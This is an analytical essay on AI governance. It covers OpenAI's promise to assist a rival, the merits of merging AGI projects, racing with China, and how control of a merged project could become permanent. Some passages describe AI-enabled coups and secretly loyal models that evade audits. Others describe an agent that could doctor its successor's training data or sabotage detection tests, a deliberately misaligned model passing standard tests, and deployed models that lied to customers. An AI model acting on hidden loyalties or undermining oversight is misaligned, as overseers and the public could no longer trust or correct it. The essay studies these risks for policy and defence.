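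The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays. But delaying a release is a much smaller step than ceasing to compete, and the agreement does not explicitly empower the committee to order help for a rival. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. Most of the people supervising the decision would therefore also be responsible for the business it would damage.

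OpenAI never defined "value-aligned" or named anyone to judge which projects qualify. Directors who wanted to keep competing could probably find something wrong with any rival's values. They could also cite Altman's view, reported by Euronews, that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that no one should have the ring. A director who agreed might refuse to help any single company reach AGI first, however careful it was.

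The test of being close is more specific, but someone still has to estimate the odds. OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so it could choose a stricter one. The phrase "before we do" is also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI gets within two years of AGI in January and a rival does so in March, but the rival then looks likely to finish first. OpenAI could keep competing if the phrase refers to getting close, but should stop if it refers to finishing.

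Assistance could mean lending engineers, sharing research, or handing over data centres and model weights. OpenAI might also have to decide whether to give up its products or keep them to pay for the help. The nonprofit would have to approve any sale of material assets, and an agreement between two large competitors could face an antitrust challenge. The Charter does not cover what happens if the other project later abandons its safety practices. OpenAI could then recall its engineers, but it could not take back what the rival had learned from its research or weights.

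The Charter also refers to a single project, although two might qualify at once. If Google and Anthropic were equally close to AGI and equally careful, OpenAI's computing power could determine which of them won. Helping one might make the other race harder. If OpenAI helped both, neither would gain an advantage, but it would speed up two competitors in the kind of late race that the promise was supposed to prevent. OpenAI could make its help conditional on an agreement between them to slow down, which would probably do more for safety than picking a winner. The Charter's case-by-case agreements could include such a condition, but both rivals would have to accept it.

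### Whether a rival has met the trigger

In March 2026 critics argued that the trigger had already been met and that OpenAI should stand aside. The timing is the stronger part of their argument. In an interview that Not For Private Gain cites in its September report, Altman predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would be running a system internally that he would call AGI. Amodei estimates that the American developers are usually only a few months apart. If he is right, anyone who accepts Altman's forecast should probably give at least one rival a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

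The same forecast weakens the rest of the case, because it puts OpenAI at least as close to AGI as its rivals. Critics would have to show that another developer was closer, and a better score on current tests would be only weak evidence of that. OpenAI would also have to accept that the developer was value-aligned. Since the Charter leaves the specifics to agreements that OpenAI has yet to make, critics can argue that OpenAI ought to act, but they cannot trigger the promise themselves.

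OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since made the argument harder to win. At the briefing for the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, he said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), which cites Axios' reporting. The newsletter objects that OpenAI's launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. If OpenAI's directors adopted Brockman's personal opinion, no rival could reach AGI before OpenAI, and the company would never have to keep its promise.

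## Arguments for one project and for several

The plans for a joint project and OpenAI's promise to step aside both assume that AI would be safer with fewer developers. Brundage thinks so partly because expertise is scattered. Nobody has fully worked out how to keep very capable AI aligned with human values or protect its weights from theft, and the people best able to do so work for rival organisations. The best security engineer in the field helps only one project, which may not have the most capable model. A merged project could have all these people work on its most capable model.

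He also thinks a merger would give the leading project more time, because a project far ahead of the others could stop for months and still lead. If the lead were big enough, small developers would gain little from ignoring safety, because even ignoring it completely would not let them catch up.

Brundage also argues on moral grounds that the builders of superhuman AI should answer to all of humanity and share the benefits with everyone, because the technology would endanger everyone. This is a good argument for broad control, but broad control does not require a merger. Governments could give the public a say in the risks that five separate companies take.

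The argument about time supports merging more directly, though it depends on the size of the lead. Brundage expects a merger to widen the lead because each company has much less than half of the relevant computing power, and companies sometimes surprise one another with new results, which suggests that each knows things the others do not. He accepts that capable outsiders would limit how long the project could pause. A lead would help less if AI became dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to design a new biological weapon. Slower developers would eventually reach that level, so the leader would have to use the extra time to prepare defences.

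### Competition among Western developers

In a December 2024 Forethought note, updated in March 2025, Davidson and Hadshar ask whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They define centralising as leaving one organisation to do all the pre-training, whether the others join it or shut down. They accept that this would reduce racing between Western companies. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

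But competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible. If customers want safe models and can tell which ones are safe, companies will compete to build them. How much a merger would help therefore depends on whether this pressure outweighs the pressure to neglect safety, and on how well the government could regulate separate companies.

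One commenter on the forum copy of the note saw little sign of such competition in 2024. The commenter said that companies had published research on how models work inside, for example, but little that bore directly on their products. The companies felt some pressure to publish a safety policy, but not enough to make it a strong one. The commenter also doubted that a company that solved alignment would share the solution with its competitors, because it would be valuable intellectual property.

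A reply, apparently by Davidson, argues that one responsible company could still change what all the others do. It might solve alignment, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or show that a careful developer can also make money. Regulators could then reject the excuse that safety is impractical. He thought such evidence would be meaningfully less likely if only one of the five leading companies, picked at random, survived. The commenter guessed that a shared alignment solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the experimental evidence 30%, and the example of good practice 20%.

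They disagree partly about whether a well-aligned AI could protect people from a badly aligned one. If it could, five attempts at alignment are better than one. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, in which case each extra project is another chance of disaster.

They returned to the subject after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. The commenter had noticed that several companies were releasing models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted somewhat against competition on safety, though he doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. On this later view, reducing five American developers to two might be an improvement, although the note can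 seem to support keeping all of them because it compares one project with several.

Customers also can't easily reward the kind of safety that matters most. They notice when a model lies to them about its work, but they would not notice if it behaved well in ordinary use and pursued its own aims only when it had the chance. Competition would therefore do little to prevent this second problem unless outside experts could test for it and customers trusted the results.

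The commenter also objected that regulation strict enough to stop the racing would itself amount to centralisation. Davidson replied that a regulator who approves training runs does not have sole control of the technology.

### Racing with China

A larger American lead could reduce racing with China, even if the United States got that lead by developing AI faster. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and need a year to make a dangerous new model safe. If they stop for the year, China overtakes them. If pooling their computing power increased the lead to 14 months, they could stop for the year and still be two months ahead. Davidson and Hadshar note that this reasoning is more reliable when the winner takes nearly everything and both sides act rationally. The American government would also need to know how big its lead was, since it might keep racing if it underestimated the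 lead.

The United States would also have to choose to use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would give it room to do so. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not start a war to stop the United States from getting that far.

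Pooling might not lengthen the US lead, because China could pool its own developers in response. If China did this more efficiently, the lead would shrink and both countries would be developing AI faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect China to speed up, because they think a government-backed merger would do more than the same progress by private companies to persuade Chinese leaders that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate. A commenter suggested that a merger intended to make AI safe might have a different effect. One of the authors agreed, but thought the United States was much more likely to merge its projects to beat China.

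How much an American merger would provoke China depends on what China is already doing. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence, at least not publicly. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. But they think China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that a race is under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent does. If they are right, an American merger meant to win the race could help to start it. But if China is already putting everything it can into a secret programme, a merger would provoke little extra effort and could widen the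 American lead.

The merger might also slow US AI development. Davidson and Hadshar say this could happen through bureaucracy, a loss of innovation, or Chinese retaliation such as a blockade of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. One forum reply, which another commenter attributes to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, calls the slowdown the most important consideration and predicts it would be massive.

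The reply's main example is fusion power. According to the reply, researchers on many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one large reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century. Another commenter thought that fusion was too hard before modern magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that this difficulty led to centralisation. According to an estimate in a further reply, about half of this century's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s. This suggests governments may have neglected some promising ideas, although investors' interest in a design does not show that it works.

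Someone who wants more time for alignment research might welcome a slowdown. One author accepted this as a reasonable position, but would rather slow down deliberately, when safety work needs it, than through bureaucracy. If a Western project became sluggish and China did not, the West would lose its lead without having chosen when to slow down. A merger that included China would avoid this problem.

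### Security against theft

Merging would probably make model weights harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. In one commenter's invented example, a thief has a 50% chance of success against one merged project but only a 33% chance against each of three separate ones, because the thief has to divide the effort. But the thief needs to succeed only once, so if the three attempts are independent, the chance of stealing at least one model is about 70%. To match the merged project's 50%, each of the three would have to keep the thief's chance to about 21%.

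This assumes that the three companies have equally good models. If the one with the worst security is a year behind the others, losing its weights does less harm.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that projects should be judged on whether each is secure enough, even if a merged one would be more secure. One of them expected that the US government could, if it tried, protect between two and five projects to level 4 of the RAND framework, and perhaps to level 5. The companies were still far from that standard.

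A merged project would also be a more tempting target. Its creation might prompt China to attack sooner, before the defences were ready. If the government expanded the project to beat China, it might employ more people than the separate companies had. In one author's example, three laboratories of 100 people each become a project of 1,000, which adds 700 people who could leak secrets or spy for another country.

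Davidson and Hadshar think merging is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, because China has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. The security argument should therefore matter more to someone worried mainly about terrorists getting dangerous AI than to someone worried mainly about China catching up.

### Concentration of power

Besides removing the rivals that could expose wrongdoing, merging would reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. A company with competitors loses customers if it holds back its best model, but a monopoly could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best for itself. Davidson and Hadshar think this would weaken the rest of the world considerably, because later AI systems may give the people who have them unprecedented power to shape events.

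The project would also become closer to the government. The president and other officials can pay close attention to only so many companies, so a single project would get more help from the state and become less independent of it.

One proposed remedy is a project limited to pre-training, safety testing and the further training needed for that work. More than five private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law would ban the project from selling AI services itself and from political lobbying. This arrangement would probably lower prices and widen access, but the companies would depend on the project for every new model, and none could take over the frontier training if it cut them off.

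Brundage argues that a merged project could have widely shared control, and points to CERN and to electricity monopolies that must serve everyone under government rules. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan they considered nearly robust enough. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and they worry that a small group could take permanent control. They say merging might spread power if it slowed the United States so much that China kept up and neither country could dominate, but they give this possibility little weight.

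### A tentative verdict

Concentration of power decides the matter for Davidson and Hadshar, who judge merging probably net bad, because they expect its benefits to be modest. China would respond, and the US government could regulate and protect several companies. But they are very uncertain, and they list conditions that could make them wrong:

- The government can secure one project well enough but not several.
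- Regulation fails to restrain racing between Western companies.
- China speeds up less than expected, so merging widens the American lead.
- Someone designs a single project that shares its services widely and is safe from coups.
- The danger of AI takeover, or of world-ending weapons spreading, outweighs the danger of concentrated power.
- A very good merged project becomes achievable, or all the achievable versions of several projects are bad.
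- A merger is going to happen anyway.

Davidson and Hadshar list these conditions candidly, and several are quite plausible. They have not modelled how the dangers trade off against one another, so their conclusion relies on their low estimate of the chance of takeover.

They are more confident that the quality of a project matters more than the number of projects. A merged project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable institution, and regulation of several companies could prevent disasters or merely waste the safety teams' time. They would therefore rather improve both arrangements than promote either. One commenter gave a practical reason for this, arguing that the president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to merge, but would leave the details to people who were easier to reach and had more time to listen.

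This is sensible advice for researchers, but it does not help a government choose between the two. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that good versions of both depend on the US government doing its job well. A government that regulated five companies badly might therefore also run a merged project badly. Its mistakes would be easier to correct with five companies than after a merger.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill, by contrast, tentatively prefers an international project run by a coalition of democracies, with at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. He thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI is speeding up its own development, because by then the project could have AI systems do safety research. A monopoly could also ban especially dangerous uses and more easily protect the model weights. He expects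 the member countries to insist on checks because each would fear losing power to the others. He hesitates because the arrangement would be very unusual, might make worse decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

His doubts have grown since he wrote the piece. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. A few months' pause is worth less if AI is improving more slowly, and companies may not need to merge if customer demand already leads them to make AI safe.

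### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Davidson and Hadshar agree that people should push early for a good merger if one is inevitable, but they doubt that one is. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but Davidson and Hadshar argue that a second developer has a reason to enter if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, since each developer could cover its costs with half the revenue.

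Davidson and Hadshar's account of the economic pressure to merge underestimates how much competition lowers prices. Suppose a model costs $40 billion to train and would bring a monopolist $100 billion in revenue. If two developers each trained such a model and split the same revenue, each would make a profit of $10 billion. If competition cut total revenue to $60 billion, each would receive $30 billion and lose $10 billion. One commenter observed that rivalry had already pushed the price of AI services close to the cost of running the models. The pressure to merge may therefore be stronger than Davidson and Hadshar suggest, although they also point out that competition encourages innovation and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

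National security gives the government a reason to get involved in AI projects, but not necessarily to merge them. One commenter expected the government to take control of AGI projects but leave them separate, because merging would slow them down.

The hardest argument to dismiss is that one company might automate its own AI research and pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Davidson and Hadshar are very concerned about this, but think regulation could make the risk very low. Outsiders could oversee how the leading company trains and uses its AI. The government could also require the company to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

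Selling the weights would give thieves more places to steal them from. The government would also have to impose these rules before the leader was strong enough to ignore them. Davidson and Hadshar see much the same difficulty in a merged project's checks. The government would be better placed with several developers, at least early on, while the leader's rivals could still expose what it was doing.

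## How control of a merged project could become permanent

The rules that Davidson and Hadshar want for a runaway leader would work only if the government imposed them before the leader could ignore them. When governments broke up oil and telephone monopolies, the owners needed thousands of workers who could strike or testify, and the inspectors, judges and police who enforced the law did not work for the company. Governments might lose the ability to break up a project with the only highly capable AI, because it might need few workers and its models might do much of the inspecting and policing.

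*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize control of a country. The group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, replace human staff with AI that obeys only its leaders, or build hidden loyalties into AI that other people use. Heads of state, military officials or company executives could do this. A merger would make each of these routes easier, though none requires one.

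### Exclusive access and obedient workers

A merged project would have no competitors to take its customers, so it could keep its best model to itself for years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about abilities such as hacking, persuasion, weapons design and strategic planning. If a group inside the project used its newest model to break into a ministry's computers, the ministry might have only an older model to defend them with.

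The group would also need people to carry out its orders, which has often been a weakness of coups. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and civil servants may delay or talk to a reporter. AI that could do these jobs and obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, as the three researchers recommend, but whoever controlled the training could undo this.

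AI has already taken over much of the work inside frontier AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI escaping human control, collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little help) were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code the company adopts. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

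People check very little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agent activity, or roughly 100,000 a week. Employees read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that a misaligned AI could exploit this, but an executive who wanted to misuse the agents would also have fewer colleagues watching.

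These figures do not show that AI could replace an army or a civil service. People still set the companies' broad research priorities and decide whether to release a model. But the companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 agents will be able to develop their own successors without human direction or approval. A merged project that let them do this could continue even if most of its staff resigned in protest.

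### Loyalties that nobody disclosed

An AI model has a secret loyalty if it advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train such loyalties into models with publicly available weights. These models are proofs of concept, but they can evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. A deployed model also systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this alone does not prove that anyone intended it to.

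The loyalty can be narrow or broad. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by what activates them and by how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. A narrow loyalty might make a model approve a particular payment whenever it reads a certain phrase. A model with a broad loyalty would decide for itself when and how to help whoever it secretly serves. Auditors who found the phrase could test for the narrow loyalty, but the broad one might appear only in a situation they had not thought of.

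Someone inside a merged project would have a good chance of planting a secret loyalty in its models. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that anyone who can tamper with the training data might be able to do this. The loyalty could persist after that person left, because AI agents help to build the next model. A secretly loyal agent could doctor its successor's training data or sabotage the tests meant to detect the loyalty. Even if a new director took over and replaced the entire staff, the models might still serve the old director.

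A model can consistently favour someone without any memory of earlier conversations, because every copy starts with the same weights and those weights can produce the favouritism each time. This answers one reader of that essay, who objected that the idea of loyalty is hard to apply to AI applications because they lack the continuity of a human being.

Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install secret loyalties in its AI more easily because fewer independent experts would be able to expose them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers, which would be impossible for frontier models if one project made them all. It also advises governments to get their testing tools from a source independent of the systems under test. That might be difficult too, since the best tools for examining an advanced model could themselves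 depend on advanced models.

Even experts with access may miss a problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent case in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model researchers had trained to be misaligned. Kwon and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting secret loyalties, because such a loyalty must favour somebody in particular. Auditors can list the likely beneficiaries, such as the project's director or a foreign government, and check whether the model treats them differently. This would be easier with access to the weights and training data, which the project would have to agree to provide.

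### A lead that keeps growing

These dangers would be more serious if the project's lead widened after AI began to speed up AI research. Pistillo and colleagues explain that developers have a growing reason to automate everything, because a research process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. Once AI does most of the work, the remaining human steps cause most of the delay. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its work sessions waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, the sessions could take a fifth as long.

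Under the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, automating the last steps brings the largest gains in speed. If AI does a share *p* of the original work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating 90% of the process makes it about nine times as fast, while automating 99% makes it about 50 times as fast. A company that kept people in charge of the last 10% for safety would fall far behind one that did not. A merged project with a large lead could keep people in charge of those steps without being overtaken, which is a good argument for merging, but its leaders could also decide to remove them.

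Nobody knows how much faster the research as a whole will go. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, thinks Anthropic's internal AI is probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Some researchers expect fully automated research to fit several years of progress into one. But under Amdahl's law, the steps AI cannot speed up limit the overall gain. If experiments on scarce chips take up a quarter of the research time and AI cannot shorten them, research can never go more than four times as fast.

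Even a modest speed-up could turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose AI makes research five times as fast once a developer reaches a certain level. If the nearest rival reaches that level three months after the leader, the leader will by then have done 15 months' worth of work at the old pace. If the rival is a year behind, the leader will have done five years' worth. By Amodei's estimates, the nearest rival after an American merger would be Chinese and could be as much as a year behind, instead of a few months, when the gap started to matter most.

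Keeping companies separate offers little protection if one of them pulls far enough ahead. In the example with the three-month gap, both developers could be American companies that had never considered merging. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Competition may make such a lead less likely, but the runner-up cannot act as a check if its best model is much weaker than the leader's.

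### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar think the first project to build AGI could extend its lead until it became the world's government in practice, without anyone having planned it (*AGI and World Government*, Forethought, 2026).

The argument assumes that the project can align its AI. The project would then have to decide whose instructions the AI should follow, and the obvious choice would be to give its board the final say, including over any later change to the AI's rules. The board would therefore control the AGI and, by default, any systems it went on to build. If AI then improved itself fast enough, the project would have superintelligence before anyone else could respond. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.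 It could still give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative. The argument also depends on AI progress being fast, lasting a long time and needing little from anyone outside the project. They think such an explosion is fairly likely but do not know how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be.

They consider a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because its government has soldiers, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government's own project would not face that check. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply the equipment for making advanced chips, unless they received a copy of the weights. An international consortium would be harder to threaten, because it would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and it could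 include every country that is essential to making the chips.

This is a problem for MacAskill's proposed international project, which would unite most of the countries that could put such pressure on it. He and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies, because the members could oppose one another. If one government became authoritarian, the others would keep some control. MacAskill and Hadshar also want each country's share of the vote to be fixed, because if votes depended on population, a country could take over by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens.

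They support the choice of democracies with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is large, but 31% is still a lot of people, and the survey did not cover the leaders and officials on whom a coalition would depend.

MacAskill and Hadshar also mention the opposite possibility, in which rivals soon catch up, bottlenecks slow AI progress and governments cope well. They do not argue for it, but it is reasonable. An AI that designs a better chip still has to wait for people to build the factory, and an army needs metal, fuel and working factories. If these things take years, other governments will have time to notice and respond.

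AI progress may also accelerate steadily rather than jump suddenly. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* thought this more likely, and expected heavy competition in anything so valuable. If several developers accelerate together, none of them gets years of progress ahead of the others. And if the leader runs out of chips or ideas, a rival 12 months behind can catch up in about a year.

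That last argument assumes the leader leaves the rival alone. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to sabotage the rival, buy up the chips or persuade a government to ban everyone else. A merged project might already be protected by such a ban, since several designs forbid frontier training elsewhere. Its leaders would only need to keep that law in force, which could be much easier than stopping an existing competitor.

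### Limiting the project to pre-training

Designers of merged projects have suggested safeguards against control becoming permanent, most of which would probably work while the project's leaders were willing to obey the law. Leaders who no longer wanted to comply would be harder to restrain, because someone else would then have to enforce the rules.

The project would have less power over customers if it were limited to pre-training and safety testing, and private companies adapted and sold its models. But one version of the proposal would also let the project turn its models into AI research agents to continue its own work. The project would then have the AI workers most useful for widening its lead, and someone who took control of it could misuse them even if the project sold no products.

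The companies would notice immediately if the project stopped supplying models, and they would have the lawyers and money to fight. They would be much less likely to notice what the research agents were doing inside the project. Because the companies would all start from the same pre-trained model, they might also unknowingly spread any secret loyalty it had. If they received the weights, they could search for one in ways that a black-box audit does not allow, but if they could use the model only over the internet, they would have to rely on its answers.

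Enforcement would fall mainly to the government, which could freeze the project's money or cut off its electricity. This is a good safeguard against a rebellious director, but it would do little against a president who had captured the project, since the officials who could cut off the electricity might work for the president. Congress or a court could order them to act, but that would work only if the officials obeyed that order over the president's.

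### Selling older weights and cheap access

If a leader broke the rule requiring it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms), earlier buyers would still have their copies. They could go on running them, study them for hidden loyalties and perhaps build on them.

To enforce further sales, regulators would need to know how capable the project's best model was. A project that hid its newest model could keep selling weights based on an older one and appear to comply. Davidson and Hadshar proposed the rule for a world with several developers, where other AGI projects would buy the weights. After a merger, nobody else might have enough chips and experienced researchers to use them. A government that wanted the safeguard to work would have to pay some organisation to stay able to use the weights,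 and exempt that organisation from any ban on frontier training if the project defected.

Cheap access to models nearly as good as the project's best would spread their benefits and let outsiders test them, but the project could end that access in seconds. If hospitals, banks and police forces depended on the models, their managers might press the government to give in to the project's demands rather than live through a long shutdown. The government could fine a project that withheld access, and seize its data centres if it did not pay, but the threat of seizure would be credible only if the government could run the data centres without the project's help.

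### Split control and expiry dates

The kill switches and divided model weights that MacAskill proposes are stronger than the other safeguards because other governments could use them without the project's cooperation. Japanese or Dutch soldiers could also guard the data centres in their own countries. If the United States tried to take over the whole project, it would have to overcome foreign governments as well as its own courts.

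The switches would still fail if the project had a data centre that the other governments did not know about. Dividing an encrypted set of weights protects it in storage, but the project normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and an insider might copy it then. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so American officials would have more opportunity than anyone else to disable the switches there. Using a switch could also seriously harm the country that used it, especially if its army and economy ran on the project's models. A government might hesitate for months over a suspicious but ambiguous report, while the project prepared to operate without the foreign sites.

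An expiry date would make the project's leaders seek renewed permission. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a temporary arrangement because they think people will later understand the problem better and have AGI to help design a lasting one. But the countries negotiating the replacement might be taking advice from models that are secretly loyal to the project's current leaders.

MacAskill's draft treaty also has a timing problem, because it could postpone permanent arrangements until five years after AGI. If automated research can fit several years of progress into one, that could be when the project is strongest and the other members are least able to make demands. They could more easily enforce an earlier deadline, such as the start of fully automated research. They would still need the kill switches or control of the chip supply, because a deadline alone wouldn't give them the power to remove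 the project's leaders.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

These enforcers can act only if they know what the project has built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that by default they would not know. He guessed that frontier abilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expects leaders to hide AGI for longer, for fear of public anger, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

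Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to ignore. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that this group believes is aligned. If the AI were aligned, the group would have extraordinary power over everyone else. Even well-meaning people might be tempted to use that power, for example to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

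Whistleblowers might not help. Kokotajlo points out that a project's leaders would have good reason to tell the president early and ask for help with security. An employee who later went public would look to the president like a traitor rather than someone exposing a conspiracy.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects China to learn what is happening through spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is less convincing for competing American companies. They probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the United States, so disclosure could help a company's rivals catch up. A merged project would have no American rivals, so the case for disclosure is stronger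 there.

Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret, but he wants the company to publish its internal test scores once its models reach a certain level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. The company would also publish its safety case and let employees criticise it in public without approval. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and he is less sure of these measures than of the argument against secrecy. He also concedes that the same small group would make the decisions, although many more people could point out its mistakes.

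A project that no longer wanted to comply could give the 10,000 researchers an older model and say it was the newest. Inspectors inside the data centres could check for this by comparing the computing power in use with what the project had reported. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies' disclosures of how far they have automated their research are currently voluntary and sporadic, and each company uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a common minimum standard, with reports going directly to the government.

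A standard of this kind would let officials know when a captured project's reports stopped or no longer matched its electricity bills, but it would not stop the project. Officials would then have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to cut off its power and chips, quite possibly against the advice of a president who had known about the project all along.

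## Mathematical models of how the number of developers affects racing

The main reason to accept the danger of capture is that developers might race less if there were fewer of them. A simple contest model shows how this could happen and what it depends on.

Suppose *n* equal developers compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses a speed and gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total speed. Each unit of speed costs the developer *k*, which covers chips, staff, and its own expected loss from a disaster that would hurt every developer. The contest and its numbers are only illustrative.

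A developer moving at speed *x*, when the total is *X*, earns *Vx*/*X* − *kx*. It speeds up until one more unit of speed costs as much as it brings in, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = *k*. Equal developers choose equal speeds, so *x* = *X*/*n* and the total speed is (*V*/*k*)(*n* − 1)/*n*. If *V*/*k* is 100, this gives:

| Developers | Total speed | Speed of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
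| 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 75 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 |

A lone developer gets the whole prize however slowly it moves, so it has no reason to race. It may have other reasons to hurry, such as impatient investors or a political deadline.

A merger reduces total speed much less if it leaves out a rival. Four Western developers and one outsider have a total speed of 80, and merging the four reduces it to 50 rather than zero. Merging might also make the combined project more efficient. If it halved that project's *k*, the total would be 67, so the merger would reduce total speed by 13 instead of 30.

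The merger also makes the fastest developer faster. Each of the five moves at 16 before the merger, while the merged project moves at 25, or at 44 if pooling halves its *k*. If every developer's work adds its own danger, merging helps because it lowers total speed. But merging could make things worse if the danger comes from the most advanced model getting ahead of safety research. However, the owners of a merged project have more to lose in a disaster, which would raise its *k*. If *k* doubled, the merged project would slow to 11 and the total would fall to 33.

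### Winning by neglecting safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can win by taking risks. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

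Whether more teams raise the danger depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. Adding a team therefore raises the danger unless every team would still choose full safety. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety level at that gap divided by *e*, because the runner-up would respond to anything higher by choosing less safety itself. In this version, adding a team always raises the average danger, because it narrows the expected gap.

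With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When capabilities are public, the chance is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking, or if enmity is very low. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. The winner of five teams is more likely to cut corners than the winner of two (24% against 14%), because it faces more competition. But when it does, it gives up less safety, because the best of five teams is rarely far below the capability at which it would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than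 skill.

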